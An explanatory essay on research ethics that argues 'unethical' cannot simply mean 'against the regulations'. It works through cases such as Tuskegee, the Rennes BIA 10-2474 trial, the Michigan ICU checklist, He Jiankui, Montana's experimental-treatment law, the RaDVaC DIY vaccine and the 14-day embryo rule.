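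Redefining the moral word is one way to make the argument look conclusive. Stevenson called this a persuasive definition, which changes what a word describes while keeping its emotional force. In his example, a community uses "cultured" as a great compliment for people who are well read and acquainted with the arts. Someone who admires imagination then announces that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity, which transfers the compliment to the people he prefers. Defining unethical research as "research that breaks the regulations" transfers a condemnation in the same way. Companies can also redefine "ethical" as "compliant", so that a company that harms its volunteers can call itself ethical as long as it follows the regulations.

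In his essay *Arguing "By Definition"* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that people who argue this way usually start from features that everyone can see, when the dispute is about something else. In the old joke, a plucked chicken has two legs and no feathers, so by definition it is a human being. People who doubt that the chicken is human still agree that it has two legs. Similarly, if a critic says that a test breaks the regulations and is therefore unethical by definition, the researchers can agree that it breaks the regulations, because the dispute was about whether it would hurt anyone.

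The blogger Scott Alexander described a related mistake, which he called the noncentral fallacy. Someone puts an atypical thing in a category and demands the same strong reaction to it that people have to the category's typical members. For example, someone might condemn Martin Luther King as a criminal. He did break a law, one against peaceful protest, but people dislike criminals because they think of muggers, who hurt others for money. King did nothing like that, so his being a criminal is no reason to think less of him.

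Matthew Barnett answered Alexander in *Defending the non-central fallacy* (2021). He thinks people who argue this way are usually making a more reasonable claim, that the thing resembles typical members of the category more than we had noticed. Someone who calls animal farming cruelty may mean that it causes involuntary suffering, which is also what makes torture wrong. If so, replying that farming isn't a typical case of cruelty doesn't address their point. Barnett imagines a tribal chief who tells visiting anthropologists that throwing people into lava isn't a typical ritual sacrifice, because his gods are real.

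Barnett also defends "taxation is theft", with an argument from the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose a man runs a charity for the poor and collects for it by pointing a gun at rich people in the street. Huemer says this is theft even if the money does a lot of good, and that governments do much the same. He thinks theft is sometimes justified, so he doesn't conclude that all taxation is wrong. But he thinks if nobody may steal to pay for an art museum, a government probably shouldn't tax people for one. Hobbes would have replied that the law that imposes the tax also determines who owns what. So the argument depends on whether people own their income before tax, and calling taxation theft doesn't settle that.

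The best reply to Barnett's essay came from a commenter, who argued that if the resemblance matters, the person making the argument can explain what it is and why it matters, and then no longer needs the word. Someone who can't explain this was illegitimately using the word in place of a reason. Barnett is still right that a word can draw attention to a resemblance people had overlooked.

His defence doesn't help someone who calls a test unethical only because a rule forbids it. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors deceived hundreds of Black men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades. The study began in 1932, long before the United States had regulations on such research, so breaking regulations can't be what made it monstrous. A forbidden test resembles Tuskegee in the relevant way if the researchers lie to people or leave them to die of a treatable disease. If all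 it shares with other unethical research is that regulators forbid it, we have no reason to feel about it as we do about Tuskegee.

### Judging a forbidden act

These problems suggest an order for considering a forbidden act. Suppose a retired pharmacist gives her neighbour four of her late husband's heart tablets. Her son knows that the law forbids supplying them without a prescription, and he calls her a drug dealer.

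1. **Restate the act without the disputed word.** The neighbour takes the same tablets every day at the same dose. He ran out on a Saturday night, the local pharmacies were shut until Tuesday, and she gave him enough to last until then. She took no money, and the packet was sealed and in date.

2. **Name the features that would make it wrong.** It would be wrong if the tablets could easily harm him, if she had misled him about what they were, or if she was encouraging him to do without a doctor. "Drug dealer" suggests addiction and profit, and neither is present.

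3. **Ask what the rule was for.** The law is meant to stop people taking medicines that nobody qualified has judged safe for them. A doctor had prescribed this drug for the neighbour, so the rule's main purpose seems not to apply. But perhaps the doctor had since stopped the prescription because of his kidneys, and he was too confused or embarrassed to say so. The rule protects people from exactly this kind of mistake, so she should have asked to see his latest prescription.

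4. **Ask whether the ban adds a reason of its own.** Laws can create reasons through coordination, fair play or a promise. Nobody was relying on her to withhold the tablets, and she gained no advantage over anyone who obeyed the law. If she were still practising, she might have broken a professional undertaking.

5. **Then judge.** If she saw a current prescription and couldn't reach a doctor or an emergency pharmacist, she probably did the right thing. If she could have reached one by telephone in ten minutes, she took a small but needless risk with her neighbour's health, and her son was right to object, though not to call her a drug dealer.

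## Is it unethical to test a treatment early because the rules forbid it?

A drug company has to test a promising compound on cells and then on animals before giving it to people. Researchers use these tests to find out what the compound does and how much of it is dangerous, but they still know less than they would like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, treatments that "work miracles in test tubes and in mice" often do nothing for humans or make them worse, so somebody eventually has to take the first dose without knowing whether it will help or harm them.

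This happens in a first-in-human trial, which is usually part of Phase 1. A small number of people take the drug so researchers can see how their bodies handle it, what side effects it has and what dose to use next. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. The whole process can take 10 to 15 years. Much of the ethical worry about clinical research concerns the first volunteers, who are often healthy and so take a risk with essentially no chance of medical benefit.

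In the United States, the company must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application, under Part 312 of the agency's regulations. The application explains how the company makes the drug, what the laboratory and animal studies found, and what will happen to the volunteers. The trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), approves it. The best-known rules for these committees are in Part 46 of the federal health department's regulations, and are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They cover research that the government conducts or pays for, and the FDA has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates.

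The rules themselves make it hard to define "unethical" as "against the regulations". Under them, the committee may approve a trial only if its risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the researchers choose participants fairly. Like judges applying the constitutional ban on cruel punishment, committee members have to work out for themselves what is reasonable or fair.

### Half the patients or all of them

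The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an activity counts as research therefore depends on what the investigator is trying to learn, not on how dangerous the activity is. Asking people whether they would prefer 100 dollars or a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars is research on human subjects, although the rules exempt many harmless surveys from full review. A surgeon who improvises an untried operation, hoping only to save the patient, isn't doing research.

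The British paediatrician Richard Smithells complained in the 1970s that he needed permission to give a drug to half his patients, but not to give it to all of them. His complaint only partly applies in the United States. Doctors there can't freely give a brand-new compound even to one patient, but they can prescribe a drug already on sale for a purpose nobody has tested. Suppose a doctor suspects that an old blood-pressure drug prevents migraines. She can prescribe it to all 200 of her migraine patients without asking a committee. If she wants to toss a coin for each patient, give the drug to about 100 of them and compare the two groups, she is doing research and needs approval. The first plan exposes about twice as many people to the drug, and she may learn nothing from it because migraines often improve by themselves.

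Defenders of the rules can rightly point out that a doctor who prescribes the drug to everyone is trying to do what is best for each patient, while a trial assigns it at random. Patients in a trial may also have extra blood tests or scans that only help the researchers. So they need protection against being used for other people's benefit. That is a good reason to review trials, but it doesn't show that the trial is more dangerous or less ethical than prescribing the drug to everyone. If the doctor doesn't know whether the drug works, and tells her patients so, those who don't get it have lost nothing they had reason to expect.

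Whether a study needs review can also depend on who pays for it. According to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, a study in the United States doesn't need IRB review if it takes place outside an academic institution, has no federal funding and doesn't concern a product regulated by the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency. A psychologist who keeps students awake for three nights at her university will need approval, but a private club that does the same to its members may not, even though driving home afterward is just as dangerous for them.

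The boundary is hard to draw even for experiments people do on themselves. *Self-censorship*, an article on whether journals should publish such experiments, considers the purpose of the activity, what is done to the person and what data the experimenter collects. On this approach, a man who tries a strange diet to cure his own headaches probably isn't doing research, even if he later writes an article about it. He may be doing research if he follows the same diet for the same number of weeks with a written plan and a hypothesis about headaches in general, even though the diet would affect his body in the same way.

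### Judging a test without the rulebook

In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons were fit for duty within a week, while the others stayed ill and several were dying. Lind thought sea water was a bad treatment, but he gave it to two of the men to find out whether he was right.

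Nobody had written rules for clinical trials, so Lind can't have broken any. People can still ask whether he wronged the two sailors he gave sea water. In his favour, other surgeons were giving sailors useless remedies with complete confidence, and his test could have stopped that, though the navy took about 50 years to act on it. Against him, he was the two men's doctor and gave them something he expected to fail. It also matters whether they could have refused, and sailors in the navy weren't used to refusing.

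An early test can be unethical for several reasons, and most of them come up in Lind's case:

- The risk may be too great for what the participants, or later patients, stand to gain.
- The earlier evidence may be too weak to justify trying the treatment on people, or may suggest that it is dangerous.
- Participants may not understand what they are agreeing to, or may not be free to say no.
- Researchers may have picked people because they are poor, frightened or easy to control, and not because the science requires them.
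- The test may be so badly designed that nobody learns anything from it, which means that people took the risk for nothing.

None of these reasons is about a regulation, and people can check each of them without knowing the law. In a recent case from China, a six-year-old girl with a mutation that affected her neurodevelopment received an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital in March 2025. She died days later of a severe immune reaction, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reported that her condition was not life-threatening. Investigators found that the scientists had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates and had left her death out of their research paper. The authorities fired two researchers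 and disciplined several others, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026).

A doctor who had never read a Chinese regulation could see what was wrong. The treatment could harm the child far more than her illness was likely to. Animal evidence suggested that the treatment was dangerous, and parents can't weigh that risk if they don't know about the evidence. Leaving the death out of the paper also put other children at risk, since doctors elsewhere might have tried something similar.

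Words like "too great" and "too weak" are vague, and a rule can settle what everyone does when reasonable people disagree, for example about whether ten healthy volunteers or twenty should take a new drug before the dose goes up. Someone could object that this vagueness means only a rule can determine how much risk is too much, but not every case is doubtful. People don't need a rule to know that hiding a child's death from other doctors is wrong.

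### Approved tests that people condemned

In January 2016 the clinical research company Biotrial was testing a drug called BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. The drug belonged to the Portuguese company Bial, which hoped it would relieve pain by blocking an enzyme called FAAH. The French medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial the previous summer. Volunteers in the group that was harmed were paid about €1,900.

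Biotrial had given earlier groups daily doses of up to 20 milligrams without serious harm. Six men in the next group took 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning Biotrial gave the others another dose. The first man died a week after he was admitted, and four of the other five had neurological symptoms, some severe.

France's social affairs inspectorate concluded that the authorities had followed the regulations in approving the trial, but it found three serious faults in what happened afterwards. Biotrial hadn't found out enough about the sick man's condition before giving the other volunteers their next dose. It also hadn't told them he was in hospital, so they had no chance to reconsider. The companies then took three days to alert the regulator.

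A committee of scientists that the regulator convened had more basic criticisms. The jump from 20 to 50 milligrams was too large, and 50 milligrams was at least ten times the dose that should have blocked the enzyme completely. Evidence that the drug relieved pain was weak even in animals, and similar drugs from other companies had produced disappointing results in patients. The failure to tell the volunteers may have been illegal as well as wrong. But the plan for raising the doses was in the application that both bodies had approved, so if "unethical" means "against the regulations", that plan could not have been unethical.

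A participant's death led to a more general complaint about such approvals. Dan Markingson joined a study at the University of Minnesota in 2003, when doctors had recently considered him ill enough to be committed to hospital against his will. The study compared antipsychotic drugs that were already on sale, so it wasn't an early trial. Markingson's mother spent months trying to get him out of it. He killed himself in May 2004. The FDA inspected the study the following year and found no violations.

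The historian and bioethicist Alice Dreger asked in the Hastings Center's *Legal but Unethical* how a man that ill could have consented, especially since he apparently believed that leaving the study would get him committed. After his mother sued and lost, the university demanded $57,000 from her for its legal costs. The director of the university's IRB had testified that the board's purpose was not to protect people in trials.

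Dreger saw a pattern in this. Something terrible happens to patients, people say "There oughta be a law", and legislators or regulators provide one. The rule is meant to make people take more care, but the officials who are supposed to protect patients concentrate on keeping their institution within the law and stop caring whether legal practices are ethical. If someone complains that a legal practice is unethical, they reply, "But it isn't illegal."

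This is the same inference as the remark that a legal killing can't be murder, and here it does practical harm. If "unethical" means "forbidden by the regulations", then anything the regulations fail to cover is not unethical. Minnesota's legislative auditor didn't reason that way, and reported in 2015 that the Markingson case raised serious ethical issues.

### A checklist that needed permission

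Patients in intensive care often have a tube in a large vein, and bacteria that get in along the tube can kill them. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, drew up a checklist of five precautions. Doctors were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic, cover the patient with sterile drapes, avoid putting the tube in the groin if possible, and take out tubes that weren't needed. Official guidelines already recommended all five.

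More than 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, adopted the programme and recorded their infections. Within three months the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per thousand days of tube use to zero. By one widely quoted estimate, the programme saved more than 1,500 lives in its first 18 months.

After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections ruled in 2007 that the project was research on human subjects. Johns Hopkins had treated it as exempt from full review, and the hospitals had not sent it to their own review committees or asked patients for consent. The researchers stopped collecting data. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the New York Times, arguing that the rules seemed to be obstructing basic precautions such as handwashing.

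The office had an argument, because the project fitted the Common Rule's definition of research. It was systematic and meant to produce knowledge that other hospitals could use. The office hadn't told anyone to stop using the checklist, and any hospital could adopt it without permission, just as Smithells could give a drug to all his patients. The office objected because the hospitals wanted to find out whether the checklist worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a similar example, in which a hospital gives a checklist to half its nurses, to show how much can depend on whether a project counts as research. If it does, the nurses may need their patients' consent before using the checklist.

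It is hard to find an ethical fault in the Michigan study itself. The risks were tiny, the precautions already had good evidence behind them, and no sensible patient would have refused. The project may have needed to protect the confidentiality of its infection records, and busy nurses might have followed the checklist too mechanically. These are reasons for care, and a committee might have helped with them quickly. In February 2008 the office announced that the hospitals could go on using the checklist and monitoring the results, and that a study like this would probably have qualified for quick review without individual consent. The project had broken the rules, but it would be very odd to conclude that this announcement changed it from unethical to ethical.

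### What He Jiankui was convicted of

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He wanted to make them resistant to the virus by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third child was later born to another couple in the project. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many who hoped doctors would one day use gene editing to prevent inherited disease.

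A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of illegal medical practice because neither he nor his two co-defendants was a qualified doctor. The court also said they had sought fame and profit and overstepped the limits of medical ethics.

But He Jiankui's lack of qualifications doesn't explain why people were horrified, just as the tax evasion that sent Al Capone to prison doesn't explain why he was notorious. The offence He was prosecuted for could also cover a retired nurse who gives injections in her kitchen. The twins would have run the same risks if he had been a licensed fertility doctor.

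We can easily explain what He did wrong without citing the law. The girls didn't need the treatment, since their mother didn't have HIV and clinics already had a safe way of washing the father's sperm. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody could be sure they would work. Different cells in the same child may also carry different changes, and any harm could pass to the girls' children. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development. He also forged an ethics committee's approval, which would have been a lie even if no law had required the approval.

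Chinese health ministry rules had barred clinics from using edited embryos for reproduction since 2003, but the rules carried no criminal penalty of their own. In 2021, the legislature made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. That law describes what He did much better than "illegal medical practice" does. But nobody needed it to condemn him in 2018, and the legislators seem to have passed it because of what he did. Whether *all* such editing should be banned, even if it becomes safe, is a separate question, as is how long scientists may keep embryos in the laboratory.

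### What strict rules buy, and what they cost

The case for strict rules comes from how badly researchers behaved without them. The Tuskegee study is the most notorious American example, but there were others. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher published a list of 22 ethically doubtful studies, most of them by respected scientists. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were.

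Most of these doctors didn't think of themselves as cruel. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* argues that investigators have a built-in conflict of interest, which may stop them from noticing ethical problems in their own work. Money makes this worse. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Diet and drugs had kept his illness under control. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related treatment. An outsider with nothing to gain might have asked about those deaths, but the director of the institute that ran the trial had a stake in a company that could have profited from it.

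Review also lets people trust research they can't assess. A student who volunteers for a drug trial can't read a toxicology report, so he relies on somebody else having read it. A researcher who quietly skips the review takes advantage of that trust, even if the drug turns out to be harmless. In this case the rule itself adds a reason not to test early, because people have come to depend on it. That reason is much weaker if the researcher tells the volunteers plainly that nobody has reviewed the trial.

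The physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that ethics review causes deaths, and suggested how to count them. If review delays a study, it also delays whatever treatment the study would have supported. Suppose a treatment will prevent 2,000 deaths a year once doctors adopt it, and review holds up the trial by three months. About 500 people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody knows who these people are, just as nobody knows who dies when regulators keep a useful drug off the market.

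Whitney returned to the subject in a book, *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023). One of his examples is ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments in the 1980s with about 17,000 patients. Among those who got neither aspirin nor a clot-dissolving drug, 13.2 per cent died of heart or circulatory causes within five weeks, compared with 8 per cent of those who got both. British doctors could enrol a patient after a short conversation. American hospitals recruited slowly and wanted long consent forms, which people having a heart attack were in no state to read.

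The calculation is sound for a treatment that turned out to work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and delaying a useless drug causes few deaths. A full count would also include the people committees saved by stopping or improving bad trials, and there is no good way to count them because a trial that never happened leaves no records. So Whitney and Schneider probably haven't shown that review does more harm than good overall, but they do have a strong case against using the same slow procedure for a hand-washing checklist as for a dangerous new drug.

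Even if they are right about the harm of waiting, an individual researcher may still be a poor judge of her own case. But their argument shows that regulators can do wrong by forbidding or delaying a test.

### Across the Montana border

Federal law generally keeps unapproved drugs away from patients outside trials. Duane Morris' *Montana Set to Become a "Wild West" Hub for Experimental Medical Treatments* (2025) explains that people with life-threatening or seriously debilitating illnesses can ask for "expanded access", and that a federal Right to Try Act has given some patients another route since 2018. Montana's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025) goes much further. It lets licensed centres sell treatments that have completed Phase 1 but that the FDA hasn't approved, and patients don't have to be dying, or even ill, to receive them.

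Montana's final rules took effect on 25 July 2026. *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026) reports that companies can apply to a review board for $12,500 and, if it approves the treatment, sell it at a price they choose to anyone who gives informed consent and can pay. *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (MATR, 2026) reports that the board had approved its first drug by September. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to be running around the end of the year.

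Suppose a healthy man of sixty in Sheridan, Wyoming, wants a drug that is meant to slow ageing and has only been through Phase 1 trials. No clinic in Sheridan can sell it to him, but a licensed clinic in Billings, Montana, about two hours' drive away, could under Montana law. The drug, the dose and the man's health would be the same in both towns.

The sale may not be legal even in Billings, because the FDA has authority in Montana too. In *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (August 2026), the law firm Goodwin listed the main questions as unresolved, including whether the FDA might take enforcement action against uses that Montana allows and how far federal law overrides the state's. If "unethical" meant "forbidden by law", the man's doctor would have to wait for a federal court to rule before she knew whether she was doing wrong. She can learn more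 about whether it is wrong from what is known about the drug.

Early testing often won't show much about a drug's risks. Hamzelou reports that it sometimes involves as few as 10 healthy people. If a side effect affects one person in ten, a trial of that size has about a 35 per cent chance of missing it (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). It will also reveal little about the effects of taking the drug for years, as people would with a drug against ageing.

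Montana's law does attach some conditions that matter. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires a review board of at least five people with no stake in the centre, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who knows about outcome data. Centres must report serious harm within five days and have an agreement with a local hospital. A back-room seller in Sheridan, Wyoming, would offer none of this, so a sale in Billings, Montana, might well be more ethical. But that would be because of the board and the hospital agreement, and a careful clinic in Wyoming could arrange both.

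| | Phase 2 trial under federal rules | Montana treatment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take the drug | Patients who fit the study's criteria | Anyone with a provider's recommendation who consents and can pay |
| Who checks the plan | The FDA and an IRB | The centre's review board |
| Who pays for the drug | Usually the company | Usually the patient |
| What happens to the results | Researchers analyse them according to a plan written in advance | The centre tracks them, and the board publishes a yearly summary |

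When somebody asked the department to require IRB review, it replied that the centres "do not administer clinical trials" and so shouldn't need it. This policy creates the situation Smithells complained about, in which a centre can give a barely tested drug to every customer without the review it would face if it gave half of them a placebo. The department also declined to make centres tell patients about the Phase 1 trial during the consent process, although centres must describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes.

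Supporters of the law can argue that an adult who understands the risk and spends his own money wrongs nobody. Many people would accept that argument for a patient with a fatal disease and no other options. It is less persuasive for the man in Sheridan, who is healthy and may be paying thousands of dollars for a drug that probably won't work. The scheme may also harm other patients. Goodwin suggests it could make recruiting for ordinary trials harder, since few people would accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo if they could buy the drug nearby.

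### A vaccine in the post

In July 2020, six months into the American Covid outbreak, a group of scientists called the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC, reported that they had made their own vaccine and sprayed it up their noses. They made it from synthetic fragments of the virus's proteins and published the recipe online. By that summer they had delivered materials to 70 people. One of the leading scientists believed that if people made and took the vaccine themselves, "the FDA can't stop you".

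Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues (2020) replied in *Science* that this was wrong about the law. The FDA can't regulate someone who makes a vaccine entirely from things around the house, or someone who only publishes instructions. But it can regulate vaccines and ingredients that cross state lines, even if nobody charges for them, so sending out materials fell "squarely" within its power. The project also met the Common Rule's definition of research, but apparently didn't need an IRB's approval under that rule because no research institution was involved.

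Much of their case didn't depend on the law. They thought the group should have sought independent review whether or not any rule required it. They also argued that people who wrongly thought the vaccine had made them immune might take risks in crowds and infect others, that amateurs might prepare it badly, and that people who had taken it might be unwilling or unable to join proper trials.

RaDVaC's founder Preston Estep and the Harvard geneticist George Church answered these criticisms in *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research* (2020). They said that more than a hundred people had tried the vaccine, with a good short-term safety record. They argued that ordinary review was incompatible with their method of improving the design every few weeks, and that people were dying because of the delay. They also thought it worse to keep vaccines for a privileged few than to share them openly.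 Guerrini and colleagues pointed out in reply that IRBs had approved studies whose designs changed as they went along, including during the pandemic.

*The Bioethics of DIY Vaccine Projects*, an unsigned defence on RaDVaC's website, appeals to the old principle that scientists should experiment on themselves before they experiment on others. *Going first*, an article on vaccine self-experiments, adds that if the scientists have assessed the risks properly, there is no reason to think they face more danger than volunteers in an ordinary trial. It also mentions a professor in Brazil who planned to make RaDVaC's vaccine in his laboratory and give it away, which would have meant experimenting on other people too.

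The project is easier to judge by what the group did than by labels such as "rogue", "DIY" and "citizen science". Some scientists mixed a vaccine and took it. They mailed ingredients to other people who wanted to take it. They also published instructions for making it and warned readers that the FDA hadn't reviewed it.

The scientists who dosed themselves understood the risks better than almost any volunteer in a trial, so consent was hardly a problem. They had studied how some vaccines make a later infection worse, and had tried to design theirs to avoid this. But a reader who found the recipe online might not realize what she had failed to understand, and experts are bad at guessing how a beginner will misread their instructions.

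The project's greatest weakness was how little useful knowledge it could produce. The bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Alison Bateman-House listed what it lacked, including animal tests, dosage studies, and any plan to record and follow up everyone who took the vaccine. An article in the Deccan Herald similarly argued that unsystematic self-experiments are unlikely to produce useful information and may waste scientists' time, even where they are legal. The absence of serious side effects in a hundred people is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the vaccine prevented any infections.

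The FDA's rules exist to keep people from taking drugs that nobody independent has assessed, and to make sure somebody collects good evidence. Both purposes applied to RaDVaC, though the first hardly applied to a biologist who knew exactly what was in the vaccine. The rules may also have given the group another reason to hold back, because many Americans were already suspicious of Covid vaccines and their trust depended partly on believing that no one could skip the tests. Just One Giant Lab, an online platform for amateur science, refused to give RaDVaC a prominent place. According to *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, some members attributed the refusal to the platform's own ethical limits, which ruled out self-testing. But RaDVaC broke no promise, made no money from the vaccine and didn't pretend to have approval.

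So the scientists probably did nothing wrong by spraying their own noses. Mailing ingredients to a fellow biologist in another state was not much worse, though it was the act the FDA most clearly had the power to regulate. Publishing the recipe for everyone, with no way of finding out what happened to the people who used it, was harder to defend, and the FDA had no power to stop it. The group could have done better by asking everyone who received the ingredients to send in blood samples and report side effects, but that would have made the project look even more like research, and so like something that needed permission.

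## How did the 14-day limit on embryo research come to be read as a moral line?

British law makes it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Many other countries have the same limit, in law or in guidelines, and people often treat it as the point where research on embryos becomes unethical. The committees that proposed the limit made a much weaker claim about it.

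About a week after fertilization, a human embryo is a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells, most of which will form the placenta and other supporting tissue. It spends roughly the next week burrowing into the lining of the womb. At about day 14, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the body's future head-to-tail axis. The cells then begin to separate into the three broad types from which every organ develops. Scientists think an embryo can no longer split into identical twins after this stage. Until then, one embryo may become two people, so some philosophers doubt that it is a definite individual.

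### A number that Parliament could accept

The birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, meant that scientists could study living human embryos outside a woman's body. An advisory board to the US government suggested a 14-day limit the following year. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and another American panel did so in 1994. The law professor Henry Greely notes in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that their reasons differed. The 1979 board chose day 14 partly because an embryo has usually finished implanting in the womb by then, while the two later groups cited the primitive streak.

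Warnock's committee also wanted to make sure that the embryos could not feel pain. According to Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, the committee noted that the nervous system starts to develop at around day 17 and subtracted a few days to be safe. This left a very large margin, since Greely estimates that a fetus cannot feel pain until about 27 weeks.

Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, described how the committee reached its decision. She thought that asking when life begins would settle nothing, because eggs and sperm are alive too, although many people wanted the committee to start there. She also thought no criteria could show who is a person the way birdwatchers' criteria distinguish a yellow wagtail from a grey one, because the question is really about how we ought to treat someone. The committee couldn't rely on pain alone either, because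 that would allow a scientist to keep embryos for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate.

Warnock wrote that the choice of 14 days was, in the end, "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental". She expected some people to find the limit too lax and others too strict, but she hoped everyone would be willing to consent to it.

The limit did have some moral content. Warnock also wrote that, for most of the committee, an embryo before 14 days "did not count" and destroying it was not morally significant. Some members disagreed, because even the earliest embryo could become a person. She replied that an egg could too, in the right conditions. The majority's moral judgement was about the first 14 days, and it didn't imply that an embryo acquires moral status on day 15.

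The committee didn't think that crimes and moral wrongs have to be the same acts, either. Most members thought surrogacy was wrong, but they didn't want to make surrogate mothers criminals, because enforcing such a law would have meant prying into people's private lives.

Parliament adopted the limit in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and adds that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of 14 days. So if an embryo develops slowly and has no streak on day 15, the law still treats it as having one. This stipulation is useful because an inspector can check a date more easily than a streak. Anyone who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to ten years.

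In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview*, Warnock said that the legislation got through Parliament only because it had a definite number. "Everybody can count up to 14," she explained. The limit allowed scientists to create embryos for research and then destroy them, which her opponents called murder.

### A promise that cost nothing

For decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week, so supporters of embryo research gave up no experiments by accepting the 14-day limit. As Greely puts it, "It is easy to promise not to do something that you cannot do." Supporters could also point to the limit whenever critics warned of a slippery slope.

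The limit spread to countries including Canada, Sweden, Australia, India and China. The United States never made it federal law, but according to the Baker Institute's *Moving the Line?*, American scientists were reluctant to go past it. An essay from ASHBi (2021), a research institute at Kyoto University, describes it as a de facto international rule that scientists are expected to respect wherever they work. An embryologist trained in a country with no such law would therefore have learned the limit as part of research ethics. She would also have learned that it coincided with a striking biological event, which makes it look less like a compromise than a number of days alone would.

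In 2016, teams at Rockefeller University in New York and at Cambridge reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both ended their experiments because of the limit. The Cambridge team would have committed a crime by continuing past it. No federal law stopped the New York team, which followed what Chan calls an "internationally recognised ethical guideline".

This doesn't show that the New York scientists thought something morally important happens on day 14. Other researchers had told the public that nobody would go further, and breaking that assurance could have damaged trust in all of them. But *Why this lab-grown human embryo has reignited an old ethical debate*, a Center for Genetics and Society report on the experiments, predicted that reopening the question would upset people who did think the rule had "a firm moral grounding".

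### Moving the line

The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, the research administrator Amy Wilkerson and the legal scholar Josephine Johnston argued in *Nature* that year that scientists and governments should re-examine the limit. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research* summarizes their case. People disagree widely about when an embryo or fetus matters enough to rule out research on it. Either banning or allowing all embryo research would have ignored some of these views. The limit allowed some research while respecting many people's objections, but nobody had meant it as "a bright line denoting the onset of moral status".

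The three authors also anticipated cynicism about moving the limit, and admitted it would be justified if the limit expressed a moral truth. But they regarded the limit as a tool for balancing research against public trust, and thought people could legitimately adjust it as circumstances and attitudes changed.

Critics were cynical about the limit. The National Catholic Register's *The 14-Day Rule for Embryos Is an Offense to Humanity* (2016) accepted that the rule had never been about morality, and concluded that it was an "empty gesture" meant to prevent a public backlash. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Embryos & the 14-Day Rule* pointed out that the limit had restricted hardly any research, and that scientists wanted to revisit it just as it began to hinder their work.

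The critics are right about the years before 2016 but not about what came after, since the limit did stop the New York and Cambridge experiments. Their complaint about the timing also has some force, even if day 14 has no moral importance. Suppose a man who likes parties agrees with his neighbour to stop the music at midnight. He has no stereo, so for years the agreement doesn't restrict him. Then he buys one and asks to change the limit to two o'clock. Midnight isn't special, and he is entitled to ask. But she can fairly say that she stopped complaining about his parties in return for a limit, and that he wants to change it as soon as it would require him to turn the music off.

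This is a reason to renegotiate the limit openly, and perhaps to give opponents of the research something in return, but it isn't evidence about embryos. Likewise, to show that music at one in the morning is wrong, the neighbour has to explain how it affects her sleep.

For people who think that no embryo research is acceptable, even a 14-day limit allows too much. Tadeusz Pacholczyk, a neuroscientist at the National Catholic Bioethics Center, told Scientific American for *Ethical Guidelines on Lab-Grown Embryos Beg for Revamping, Scientists Say* that research on embryos, or anything like them, is unethical regardless of the 14-day rule. The *Register* article compares such research to killing two-year-old girls to find out how girls develop. On this view, destroying an embryo on day 3 is as bad as destroying it on day 20, so it is hard to see why extending the limit would be worse for an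 embryo that scientists will destroy anyway. Opponents could answer that a longer limit would encourage scientists to use more embryos, or would make the public more used to the practice.

Other people defend the 14-day limit without thinking that the embryo's moral status changes on that day. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, credits the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the trust it earned. Warnock told BioNews that she hoped nobody would change it. Such trust can be a good reason not to break a rule and may also be a reason not to amend it, but it depends on what people believe and expect. If the public came to accept a 30-day limit and scientists kept to it, that limit could earn trust too.

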